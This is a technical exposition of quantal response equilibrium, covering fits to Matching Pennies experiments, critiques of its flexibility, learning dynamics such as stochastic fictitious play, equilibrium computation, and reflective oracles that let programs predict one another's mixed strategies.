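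Friedman and Mauersberger use a more general argument of this kind to work out which equilibrium the principal branch selects in two-player coordination games where each player has two actions. Their result doesn't depend on the logit formula, so other noise with the same symmetries selects the same equilibrium.

Two programs that traced this path would arrive at the same equilibrium without communicating. But each would have to know that the other was using the same method, and the payoffs give neither a reason to adopt it. The method also depends on how one counts the actions. If the bridge had two identical lanes that counted as separate actions, the path would start with each driver choosing the bridge with probability two thirds.

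### Experiments with asymmetric Matching Pennies

The economist Jack Ochs published an experiment in 1995 in which people played the game with prizes of 4 and 1 for 52 periods. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the periods into four blocks and looked for the λ whose logit equilibrium made the observed choices most likely. The fits below come from *Doing statistical game theory* (2016), in which Turocy repeated their calculation and obtained the same equilibria.

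| Periods | Row's Heads, observed | Column's Heads, observed | Row's Heads, fitted | Column's Heads, fitted | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.616 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 0.610 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 0.614 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | 0.500 | 0.200 | ∞ |

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated these values of λ with payoffs converted to US cents at 1982 prices, and the two roles had different exchange rates. After the conversion, the largest prize was about 1.11 cents for both players, and Row's smaller prize was about 0.28 cents. A fitted λ of 1.85 therefore corresponds to a precision of about 0.5 for Row and 2.1 for Column in the units of the game's original table, so the fitted equilibria do not lie on the curve worked out above.

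In the first 48 periods, both players departed from Nash play in the direction that QRE predicts. Row played Heads more than half the time, and Column played it more than a fifth of the time. QRE's predictions fit the data very closely in periods 33–48, but for periods 1–16 it predicts a much larger departure by Row than occurred.

The estimate of λ in the last block is infinite because Row played Heads less than half the time. No logit equilibrium of this game has Row below a half, and the nearest point on the curve is the end where λ is infinite. The estimate therefore does not show that the players had learnt to play the Nash equilibrium. Column was still playing Heads 28.5% of the time, and against that Row should have played Heads every time. Bland and Turocy also fitted these data by a simpler method, which calculates each action's payoff from the observed frequencies and then fits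 a logit response to those payoffs without solving for an equilibrium. The two methods nearly agree in the middle blocks, but in the last block the simpler method gives λ = 0, which corresponds to choosing between the actions at random.

Even when players follow the logit rule, moderate samples leave λ uncertain. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium-based estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17. The replication also leaves the size of Ochs's sample unclear. Turocy entered 2,048 plays for the first block and got a log-likelihood of −2,796, while McKelvey and Palfrey had reported −1,747. He could not explain the difference. A block of 1,280 plays would account for the difference almost exactly.

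Another test uses the first game in Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura's 2008 experiment, as analysed by Bland and Turocy. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses one of their actions with probability 0.091, and the second chooses one of theirs with probability 0.909. The observed frequencies were 0.079 and 0.690, so the Nash prediction is close for the first player and far off for the second. With the fitted λ of 1.23, the logit equilibrium is about 0.04 and 0.67, which is slightly less accurate for the first player and much more accurate for the second.

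The logit form does less well when experimenters change the stakes. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so higher stakes should move play along the curve without changing the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this on several asymmetric games in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* and found little support for it. The model fitted significantly better when precision could differ between players. These results count against treating λ as a fixed trait that can be measured in one game and applied to another with different stakes. The older ratio rule, in which the probability of each choice is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs, would predict no effect of scale.

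Haile and colleagues also cite a 2003 study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent and identically distributed shocks in another asymmetric Matching Pennies game, and could fit the data only after allowing for risk-averse players.

All these fits assume that players know each other's true probabilities. Friedman (2019) argues that correct beliefs are as unrealistic in many settings as perfect responses, and studies noise in both. In his experiment, people's beliefs were biased in ways that depended on their role. Some of the noise in choice measured by a fitted λ may therefore come from wrong predictions.

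### Whether QRE can fit anything

Haile and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They proved that in any finite game, every profile that gives each action positive probability is a QRE for some payoff shocks with mean zero. The shocks can be independent across actions, or they can have the same distribution for every action if correlation is allowed.

The construction is simple with two actions. In the asymmetric game, it can support an absurd profile in which Row plays Heads with probability 0.1 and Column plays Heads with probability 0.3. Heads is then worth 1.2 to Row and Tails 0.7. The construction adds no shock to Row's Heads and a mean-zero shock to Tails, equal to +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. When the shock is +1, Tails totals 1.7 and beats 1.2, so Row plays Tails 90% of the time, as the profile requires. For Column, Heads is worth 0.9 and Tails 0.1, and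 a mean-zero shock to Tails of +1 with probability 0.7 and −7/3 with probability 0.3 makes Column play Tails 70% of the time. The profile is therefore a QRE, even though both players usually choose the worse action.

Correlated shocks can do the same even when they have the same distribution. Let the shock to Row's Heads be uniform between −5 and 5, and let the shock to Tails be that number plus 1, with values above 5 wrapping round to the bottom of the interval. Both shocks are then uniform between −5 and 5, but the shock to Tails is larger by exactly 1 in 90% of cases, which outweighs the 0.5 advantage of Heads.

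Without restrictions on the shocks, a good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE. Haile and colleagues add that their theorem is not a criticism of the concept, and that the usual logit assumption excludes most behaviour in many games, though sometimes less than one would expect. They recommend comparing related games while keeping the distribution of the shocks fixed or restricted. The experiment on payoff magnitudes is a test of this kind, and the logit model did badly in it.

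Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) by putting conditions on the response rule instead of on the shocks behind it. A regular response rule gives every action positive probability and changes smoothly with payoffs. It is also responsive, so raising one action's payoff while the others stay the same raises that action's probability, and monotone, so actions with higher expected payoffs always have higher probabilities. Independent, identically distributed shocks with a suitable density always lead to such a rule, but the artificial shocks above do not.

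In the asymmetric game, monotonicity alone gives a sharp prediction. If Row played Heads half the time or less, Heads would be at least as good as Tails for Column, so q would be at least 0.5. But then Heads would be worth more than Tails to Row, so Row would have to play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So p is above 0.5. Column therefore prefers Tails, so q is below 0.5, and Row must prefer Heads, so q is above 0.2. Every regular QRE lies in this rectangle, which covers 15% of the square of possible profiles. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside it and the last one falls outside.

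Friedman and Mauersberger call QRE without restrictions "completely vacuous" and find that even regular QRE is loose in many games. They therefore add symmetry, which means that the players share one response rule that depends only on payoff differences and not on the names of the actions. With two actions each, the player with more at stake, meaning a larger payoff difference between the two actions, must play further from 50–50. In the asymmetric game, Row's probability of Heads must exceed Column's probability of Tails exactly when 5q − 1 exceeds 2p − 1. This cuts the permitted area from 15% to about 8% and leaves two regions that touch at a single point, p = 5/7 and q = 2/7. The logit curve runs from one region into the other, so it has to pass through this point, which is why an exact solution exists there.

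Ochs's first two blocks fail this stricter test. With payoffs in cents, Row had more at stake than Column but played closer to 50–50, so no shared rule fits those frequencies exactly. In two other sets of Matching Pennies experiments, Friedman and Mauersberger found that the symmetric version does nearly as well as the regular one, despite its much narrower predictions. They interpret the remaining failures as a sign that one role's choices are noisier than the other's, perhaps because its decision is more complex.

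In their later survey, Goeree and colleagues call the objection irrelevant because practically all applied work assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, but this is too strong if people differ from each other. *Quantal Response*, a paper on mixed populations, considers a single representative player who stands for people with different response rules. Even if each person's shocks are independent and identically distributed, the representative's need not be. However, if every person's rule is regular, the representative's is too. The conditions on response rules are therefore a better defence than the conditions on shocks, because they still hold after averaging across people.

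### Other penalties and a continuum of types

*Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy derivation to generalise further. Each player chooses a mixed strategy π to maximise λ × expected payoff − f(π), where f is a convex penalty. If f is negative entropy, the result is the logit rule. Other choices of f give different measures of how far π is from some standard behaviour, such as uniform play.

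To prove that an equilibrium exists, Shukla and colleagues treat each mixed strategy as a single action in the penalised game. The set of mixed strategies is compact and convex, and the penalised payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. A 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen guarantees that games of this kind have a Nash equilibrium, which is the generalised QRE. With f = 0, their existence theorem reduces to Nash's. They also give a condition for uniqueness, which broadly requires the penalties to curve the players' payoffs strongly enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other.

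If f is strictly convex, each response is unique and continuous, so Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. If f is only convex, a player can have several optimal responses, and the tie-breaking problem can return. One example is the total variation distance from uniform play, a penalty that equals |p − 1/2| when there are two actions. A player with this penalty plays 50–50 when λ times the payoff difference is below 1 and always plays the better action when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture between these two responses is optimal. In the asymmetric game with λ = 2, the only equilibrium is p = 0.75 and q = 0.3. Row still favours Heads because of its larger prize, but both players are at the point where their response jumps. As in a Nash equilibrium, they are indifferent between mixtures, and the response rule doesn't determine which one they choose. The rule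 also gives some actions zero probability, so it isn't regular.

Players can also differ in what they privately know. Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, study games with two actions in which each player first learns a private type, a number from 0 to 1 that might represent the cost of volunteering or a signal about the state of the economy. A strategy gives the probability of choosing one of the two actions for every type, so the set of strategies has infinitely many dimensions. QRE is not well defined if noise has to put positive probability on all of these strategies. Friedman and Gonçalves therefore treat each type as a separate agent that chooses noisily between the two actions. When the set of actions is infinite, a logit equilibrium may not exist.

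They prove that an equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous and monotone in type, and they describe every such equilibrium. A function from types to probabilities is a QRE for some regular response rule if and only if it is continuous and strictly monotone, and the type that plays 50–50 is indifferent between the two actions. A researcher can check these conditions on data without assuming the logit formula or solving for a fixed point.

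Friedman and Gonçalves applied the test to a 2009 experiment by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey on the compromise game, in which each player privately learns their own strength and then chooses to fight or compromise. The choices were consistent with monotonicity, but players at the strength where each action was chosen half the time would have earned strictly more from one of them. No regular response rule combined with correct beliefs can therefore explain the data.

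## Whether repeated smoothed responses reach the equilibrium

Every finite game has a logit equilibrium at every precision λ, but the players may not be able to reach it. They could start from any strategies and each repeatedly give a logit response to the others' latest probabilities. If the probabilities stop changing, they are an equilibrium, but they may never stop, because each player responds to the others' latest probabilities while the others are changing them.

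### Simultaneous responses in Matching Pennies

Suppose the loser in Matching Pennies gets −1 instead of 0. This doubles every payoff difference, so λ = 1 here corresponds to λ = 2 in the earlier version. If Even plays Heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, their next probabilities are

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4q − 2))) and q′ = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(4p − 2))).

The equilibrium is p = q = 1/2 for every λ. Near it, the response curves have slopes of about λ and −λ. If p and q deviate from 1/2 by small amounts x and y, their next deviations are therefore about λy and −λx. Each round rotates the pair of deviations by a right angle and multiplies its length by λ, so the linearised response has eigenvalues ±iλ. The probabilities spiral towards the equilibrium if λ is below 1 and away from it if λ is above 1.

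The table shows both cases, starting from p = q = 0.6.

| Round | Even, λ = 0.5 | Odd, λ = 0.5 | Even, λ = 2 | Odd, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.977 | 0.023 |

With λ = 0.5, the distance from equilibrium roughly halves each round. With λ = 2, play approaches a four-round cycle in which each player's probability of Heads is 0.979 for two rounds and 0.021 for the next two. Even keeps copying Odd's last choice, and Odd keeps reversing Even's. Taking turns doesn't help, because the deviation is then multiplied by −λ² after each player has responded once, so it still shrinks only if λ is below 1.

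Smaller steps do help. If each player moves only a fraction α of the way from their current probability to their logit response, the eigenvalues become 1 − α ± iαλ. Their squared size is (1 − α)² + α²λ², which is below 1 exactly when

α < 2 / (1 + λ²).

More precise players can still reach the equilibrium, but they have to take much smaller steps. With λ = 2, play converges with any step below 0.4, and the best step, 0.2, removes about 11% of the deviation each round. With λ = 10, the step has to be below about 0.02, and even the best one removes only 0.5% each round.

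In the limit of very small steps, the probabilities change continuously, each at a rate equal to the response minus its current value. The eigenvalues of this process are −1 ± iλ. Their real part is −1 whatever λ is, so the equilibrium is stable at every precision. A large population behaves roughly this way when only a few people revise their choice at any moment.

### Why low precision is enough in any finite game

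Full simultaneous responses converge in every finite game if λ is small enough, because a change in the players' strategies then produces a smaller change in their responses. If a player's expected payoffs change by a distance d, the logit response changes by at most λd, a bound that Shukla and colleagues also use in a convergence proof. Expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities, so each finite game has a constant L such that changing the strategy profile by d changes the payoffs by at most Ld. One round of responses therefore multiplies the distance between any two profiles by at most λL, which is less than 1 when λ < 1/L.

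If λL is below 1, the response map is a contraction, so it brings any two points closer together. There can't be two equilibria, because the map would leave both where they are. From any starting point, each round reduces the distance to the single equilibrium to at most λL times its previous value.

In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, L is 2, so this argument guarantees convergence for λ below 1/2. Convergence actually holds for λ up to 1, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The argument must also fail for large λ in any game with several strict Nash equilibria, because the game then has a logit equilibrium near each of them.

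### Learning from the record of past play

Players who can't see each other's probabilities can still count each other's actions. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses an exact best response to the frequencies of the others' past actions. These frequencies may converge to a mixed equilibrium, but the players keep switching between pure actions. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps proposed stochastic fictitious play, in which new random shocks to payoffs in every round make each choice a smoothed response to the past frequencies.

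After t rounds, the next action moves the recorded frequency 1/(t + 1) of the way towards that action. On average, the record therefore takes a partial step towards the smoothed response, with α = 1/(t + 1). As t grows, α eventually falls below any fixed threshold, including 2/(1 + λ²), so in the long run the record follows the continuous-time process, apart from steadily shrinking random disturbances.

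In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved that this process converges in four classes of games to quantal response equilibria for the given distribution of shocks.

| Class of game | What happens with probability 1 |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum games | The record converges to the unique equilibrium |
| Symmetric two-player games with a fully mixed evolutionarily stable strategy, when players come from one population | The record converges to the unique symmetric equilibrium |
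| Potential games, in which one common function captures every player's incentives | The record approaches the set of equilibria if the shocks are smooth enough, and generically converges to a stable one |
| Supermodular games, in which higher actions by one player make higher actions more attractive to the others | The record converges if the equilibrium is unique; otherwise the proof covers only some cases |

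An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that earns more against any slightly different strategy than that strategy earns against itself.

The proof for zero-sum games uses the sum of the players' regrets, where each player's payoff includes a bonus for randomness, like the entropy bonus behind the logit rule. A player who moves towards their smoothed response reduces their own regret and also changes the other player's. In a zero-sum game, the players' effects on each other's regret cancel, so total regret keeps falling until it reaches zero. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) extends the argument to games that become zero-sum after harmless changes to the payoffs, such as multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant. These include every generic two-player game in which each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed.

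In the two-road game, which equilibrium play reaches can depend on whether the drivers share a record. The game is a potential game, and its mixed equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable. If λ = 2 and pairs of drivers come from one population with a single shared record, the record converges to the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone takes the bridge with probability 0.66. If driver A and driver B instead have separate records, any small difference between them grows, and play converges to an equilibrium in which one takes the bridge with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.12. The symmetric equilibrium still exists, but drivers with separate records move away from it for any λ above about 1.07, where the path of logit equilibria splits.

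With three players, play can fail to reach the equilibrium even when the players adjust in very small steps. In a version of Matching Pennies that James Jordan devised in 1993, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. The only logit equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the continuous-time process has eigenvalues −1 − λ and −1 + λ/2 ± iλ√3/2. The last two have a positive real part when λ is above 2, so play spirals away from the equilibrium however slowly the players adjust. Hofbauer and Sandholm report an earlier proof by Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch that stochastic fictitious play cycles in this game instead of converging.

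Repeated smoothed responses can also fail to reach equilibrium in two-player games. Hofbauer and Hopkins proved that if a game has an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium and can't be rescaled into a zero-sum game, some penalty on unequal probabilities makes that equilibrium unstable when the noise is small. Their proof allows penalties that payoff shocks can't produce, but they conjecture that the result also holds for shocks alone.

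Later results fill some gaps in the table. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) claims to prove convergence for all supermodular games. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games* (2019) shows that in almost all potential games with two actions per player, play converges to a neighbourhood of a pure Nash equilibrium, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the smoothing is reduced. These two results concern the long run, while *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) gives guarantees after a limited number of plays. It covers networks where each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour and all payoffs add up to zero.

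All these players treat the record of past play as if it came from opponents who never change, which is false while everyone is learning. Bayesian players, discussed later, can instead consider strategies that their opponents might follow over the whole repeated game.

### Precision that depends on stability

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) lets λ, so far a fixed property of the players, grow with experience. Players estimate payoffs more accurately when the others' behaviour stays the same, so Compte assumes that λ rises only as long as repeated logit responses settle down.

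The procedure starts at λ = 0, where every player chooses each action with equal probability. It raises λ slightly, repeats full simultaneous logit responses from the previous equilibrium until they converge, and then raises λ again. It stops when the responses no longer converge to a locally stable equilibrium, meaning one that play returns to after any small disturbance. The last λ is the barrier to learning, and the equilibrium there is the limit QRE. If the procedure never stops, it leads to a Nash equilibrium.

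In one of Compte's examples, two players each choose a date from 1 to 100 at which to leave a game, and a pie grows by one unit per date until the first player leaves. That player gets 70% of the pie and the other gets 30%, or each gets half if they leave together. If the other player plans to leave at 50, leaving at 49 earns 34.3, while leaving at 50 earns 25 and leaving later earns 15. With exact best responses, each player undercuts the other by one date until they reach date 3.

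The logit responses converge for λ up to 0.3. At λ = 0.3, the most likely date in the QRE is 42, far from any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. For λ between 0.31 and 29.9, the responses cycle. At λ = 10, for example, the best date falls from 60 to 3 through almost every value in between, then jumps back to 60. At λ = 30 and above, the responses settle again, with a best date of 2, but players whose precision λ rises gradually from zero never reach this outcome.

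The cycle arises because early departures leave little to share. Once play shifts towards early dates, all the late dates earn nearly the same, and the logit rule gives many of them some probability. The chance that the other player will stay late then makes waiting worthwhile again.

In two experiments with games of this type, people's choices were about as spread out as in the limit QRE, but people tended to leave earlier than it predicts. Compte points out that they would have earned more by staying longer, given what the others did, and suggests that experience would lead them to stay longer. However, people in both experiments played the game repeatedly, so they already had some experience.

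Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same factor changes the barrier λ but leaves the limit QRE unchanged. This fits the experiments in which higher stakes had little effect on play, which a fixed λ could not explain. For Ochs's asymmetric Matching Pennies, with payoffs in cents as before, the procedure gives a barrier of about 2.5. Row then plays Heads with probability 0.62 and Column with probability 0.34. These predictions use no fitted parameter and are close to the observed averages over the first 48 periods, which were 0.57 and 0.35.

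The limit on λ depends heavily on assuming that players respond fully and at once. Ochs's game has only a mixed equilibrium, so slow enough adjustment is stable at every λ. With such adjustment, the limit would disappear and the prediction would move to the Nash equilibrium. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adaptation would raise the limit.

Small errors can also remove the instability that keeps repeated responses from reaching equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 80 to 200. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays an equal penalty. With a bonus of 80, responses are unstable only for λ between 0.04 and 0.07. If players sometimes miss their intended claim by a small amount, this unstable range disappears and their intended claims fall all the way to 80. In the game with the growing pie, similar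 errors leave the limit QRE almost unchanged unless the errors are large.

### Computing smoothed equilibria

A program looking for an equilibrium can choose its own step size. Shukla and colleagues' algorithm for generalised QRE again uses steps of 1/(t + 1), but the players don't have to know the payoffs. In each round they submit mixed strategies to a simulator, which plays the game many times and reports to each player how many times each of their actions came up and the total payoff from that action. Each player estimates how much raising each probability would improve their penalised payoff, multiplies each probability by an exponential of that estimate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The player then takes a partial step towards this target. Each action's probability in the target has a lower limit, which shrinks over time, so that the algorithm keeps sampling rare actions.

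A gap function that is zero only at an equilibrium measures the remaining error. After T rounds, its expected value is provably at most a constant times log(T)/T. But the number of simulated games needed grows like T⁴, so reducing the error tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many games.

The proof assumes a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium. Zero-sum games with an entropy penalty satisfy this condition at every λ, but many coordination games don't satisfy it at high λ. The proof also requires the slopes of the penalised payoffs to change at a bounded rate. Entropy violates this requirement near pure strategies, so the proof doesn't fully cover the logit case that Shukla and colleagues use in their experiments. In Matching Pennies with λ = 1, their algorithm came about ten times closer to equilibrium than the next best method in roughly 1,000 rounds. In two-player games with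 less regular payoffs, the algorithm was steadier than the alternatives but no more accurate.

No algorithm is likely to work quickly for every game and every λ. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, and so is finding a very accurate approximation of one. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the hardest of them have no known efficient algorithm. Logit players' regret shrinks towards zero as λ grows, so a fast algorithm for finding logit equilibria at high λ would also find very accurate approximate Nash equilibria.

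Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, avoid this difficulty by making players noisy and averse to risk. They show that a class of the resulting equilibria can be computed efficiently in every finite game, and also in Markov games with a fixed number of stages, where actions affect which game the players face next. This approach does not make Nash equilibria easier to find, because it changes what the players want as well as how precisely they choose.

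Without noise, risk aversion can leave a game with no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can happen when players dislike all the randomness in a game, including their own. Such a player can rank a mixture of two actions below both of them. The set of best responses is then no longer convex, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

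## An oracle that lets programs predict each other

Matching Pennies shows that two programs can't always predict each other's actions, but an equilibrium only requires them to know how likely each action is. The learning procedures in the last section approach those probabilities gradually and don't always reach them. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues defined a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives programs these probabilities on request, even when the programs' behaviour depends on its answers.

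### The two conditions

The programs in this setting can toss coins with any rational probability and can call the oracle, O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is one of these programs and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every program M that is certain to stop and return either 0 or 1:

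- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or randomise between them in any proportion. Each call uses an independent random draw, even if a program repeats a query. The probability of answering 1 to each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

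Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 to (M, 0.2) and 0 to (M, 0.5), and it may answer (M, 0.3) either way. A program can estimate M's probability of returning 1 by binary search, starting with p = 1/2 and halving the remaining interval with each query. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1024. The program never runs M, so the endless mutual simulation of Matching Pennies can't start. The search reveals M's probabilities but not the outcome of M's next random draw.

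### The liar program

The simplest program that contradicts predictions of its own output is M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), which queries the oracle about itself and returns the opposite of the answer.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 0.5, M returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1, making x = 1. If x is above 0.5, M returns 1 less than half the time, so x must be 0. Both cases contradict their assumption about x, so x must be 0.5. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, in which case the oracle may randomise. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 0.5.

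The oracle's coin doesn't have to be fair. If the liar's threshold is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same argument gives x = 0.75, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.25.

A program could be written to detect the randomising, but the oracle's probabilities depend on how the program uses its answers. Suppose M makes the query (M, 0.5) twice, returns 1 if the two answers differ, and otherwise returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 0 only when both answers are 1, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − x². The only consistent value is x = √0.5, or about 0.71, and M still returns 1 exactly half the time.

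Some queries have several consistent answers. For example, the program M = O(M, 0.5) returns the oracle's answer unchanged, and it could return 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 without contradiction. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about this program.

### Agents that choose through the oracle

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose the better one. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected payoffs of the two actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that simulates the agent's world once with each action, and then returns 1 with probability

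(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2.

E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, averaged over the world's randomness. The agent is the program A = O(E, 1/2).

If action 1 is better, U₁ − U₀ is positive and E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, so a reflective oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. If action 0 is better, the probability is below 1/2 and the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer anything, and either action maximises the agent's expected payoff. Conversely, an oracle that broke either condition on this query would make the agent take the worse action with positive probability. So A maximises its expected payoff if and only if the oracle is reflective on (E, 1/2).

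Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. Dividing by 20 gives payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent takes action 0. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

The world that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. This causes no infinite regress, because each agent makes a single oracle call and stops. The agent can't replace the oracle by estimating both payoffs and taking the action with the larger one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this method fails when the payoffs are equal, because no estimate of finite precision can confirm a tie. With the oracle, the agent can act without knowing that the payoffs are equal.

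Suppose that n such agents play a game, each with its own program Eᵢ. By the argument above, agent i plays a best response to the others exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2). The agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n of these queries. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so the agents' random choices are too, as a mixed-strategy equilibrium requires.

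Every reflective oracle thus gives a Nash equilibrium of every such game. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. They fix the answers to the n queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then choose suitable answers to all other queries.

These are still ordinary best responses, because the oracle correctly predicts the other agents' choices but gives no information about how they would have reacted if the agent had chosen differently.

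### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Suppose Even plays Heads (action 1) with probability p and Odd plays it with probability q. Even's expected payoff is q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, so Even's program E returns 1 with probability (2q − 1 + 1)/2 = q. Odd's program returns 1 with probability 1 − p. Even's query therefore tests whether Odd plays Heads more than half the time, and Odd's query tests whether Even plays Tails more than half the time.

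A reflective oracle's answers to these queries are the players' best responses, so p = q = 1/2 is again the only consistent pair. Together, the two players form a liar program, with each running half of it. Neither player's code randomises its choice, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

In the version where Row gets 4 for matching on Heads, the oracle has to answer 1 to Row's query half the time and to Column's query a fifth of the time.

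Separate calls to the oracle must be independent. Odd knows Even's source code and can send the oracle the same query as Even, but Odd gets a fresh random draw that carries no information about Even's answer. If the oracle gave every caller the same random answer, Odd could find out Even's action and play the opposite.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many queries at once, and programs can make the answer to any query depend on the answers to others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that consistent answers exist by extending Nash's fixed-point argument for finite games to infinitely many unknowns.

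They describe a candidate oracle by two functions. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed value for the probability that M returns 1. A program here includes the contents of its memory, so taking one step of computation turns a program into another program. The function φ maps each pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that satisfy these rules:

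| Case | Requirement |
|---|---|
| eval(M) is above p | query′(M, p) = 1 |
| eval(M) is below p | query′(M, p) = 0 |
| eval(M) equals p | query′(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1 |
| M's next step is an ordinary computation leading to N | eval′(M) = eval(N) |
| M's next step is a coin toss | eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two resulting programs, weighted by the coin's probabilities |
| M's next step is an oracle call | The same average, with the weights given by query |
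| M stops | eval′(M) is M's output if that is 0 or 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 otherwise |

A pair that belongs to its own image satisfies all the rules with query′ = query and eval′ = eval. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such a pair exists using Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, which has the same conditions on the set and the map as Kakutani's theorem.

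Each pair (query, eval) is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1. The set of all such lists is convex, because averaging two of them gives another. It is also compact if convergence means that each number in the list converges separately. The image of a pair is nonempty, closed and convex, because each rule either fixes a number or allows the whole interval from 0 to 1.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that a sequence of pairs and a sequence of responses to them both converge, and that each response obeys the rules. The rules for eval′ are equations between averages, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, suppose that eval(M) is above p in the limit. It is then above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from that point onwards and also in the limit. The same argument works when eval(M) is below p, and at equality there is nothing to check. If the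 oracle had to give a fixed answer at equality, this last step would fail, just as it did for the driver who always took the bridge when indifferent.

We still need to show that eval gives the true probabilities. By induction on T, for every number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that M returns 0 within T steps. If M is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, these bounds meet as T grows, so eval(M) equals the probability that M returns 1. The rules for query then become the two conditions on the oracle.

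If M might run forever, eval(M) can take a range of values. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. Then eval(M) can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a definition that covers these programs from the start. It requires a cutoff somewhere in that range, with the oracle answering 1 for every p below it and 0 for every p above it.

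### Building an oracle from a finite game

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a partial converse, deriving the oracle's answers from the equilibria of a finite game. The proof starts with n queries (Mᵢ, pᵢ), where each program Mᵢ calls the oracle at most B times and only about these n queries. Each query is assigned a main player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. Action 0 has payoff pᵢ, and action 1 must have an expected payoff equal to the probability that Mᵢ returns 1. The player's best responses are then exactly the answers that the two conditions permit.

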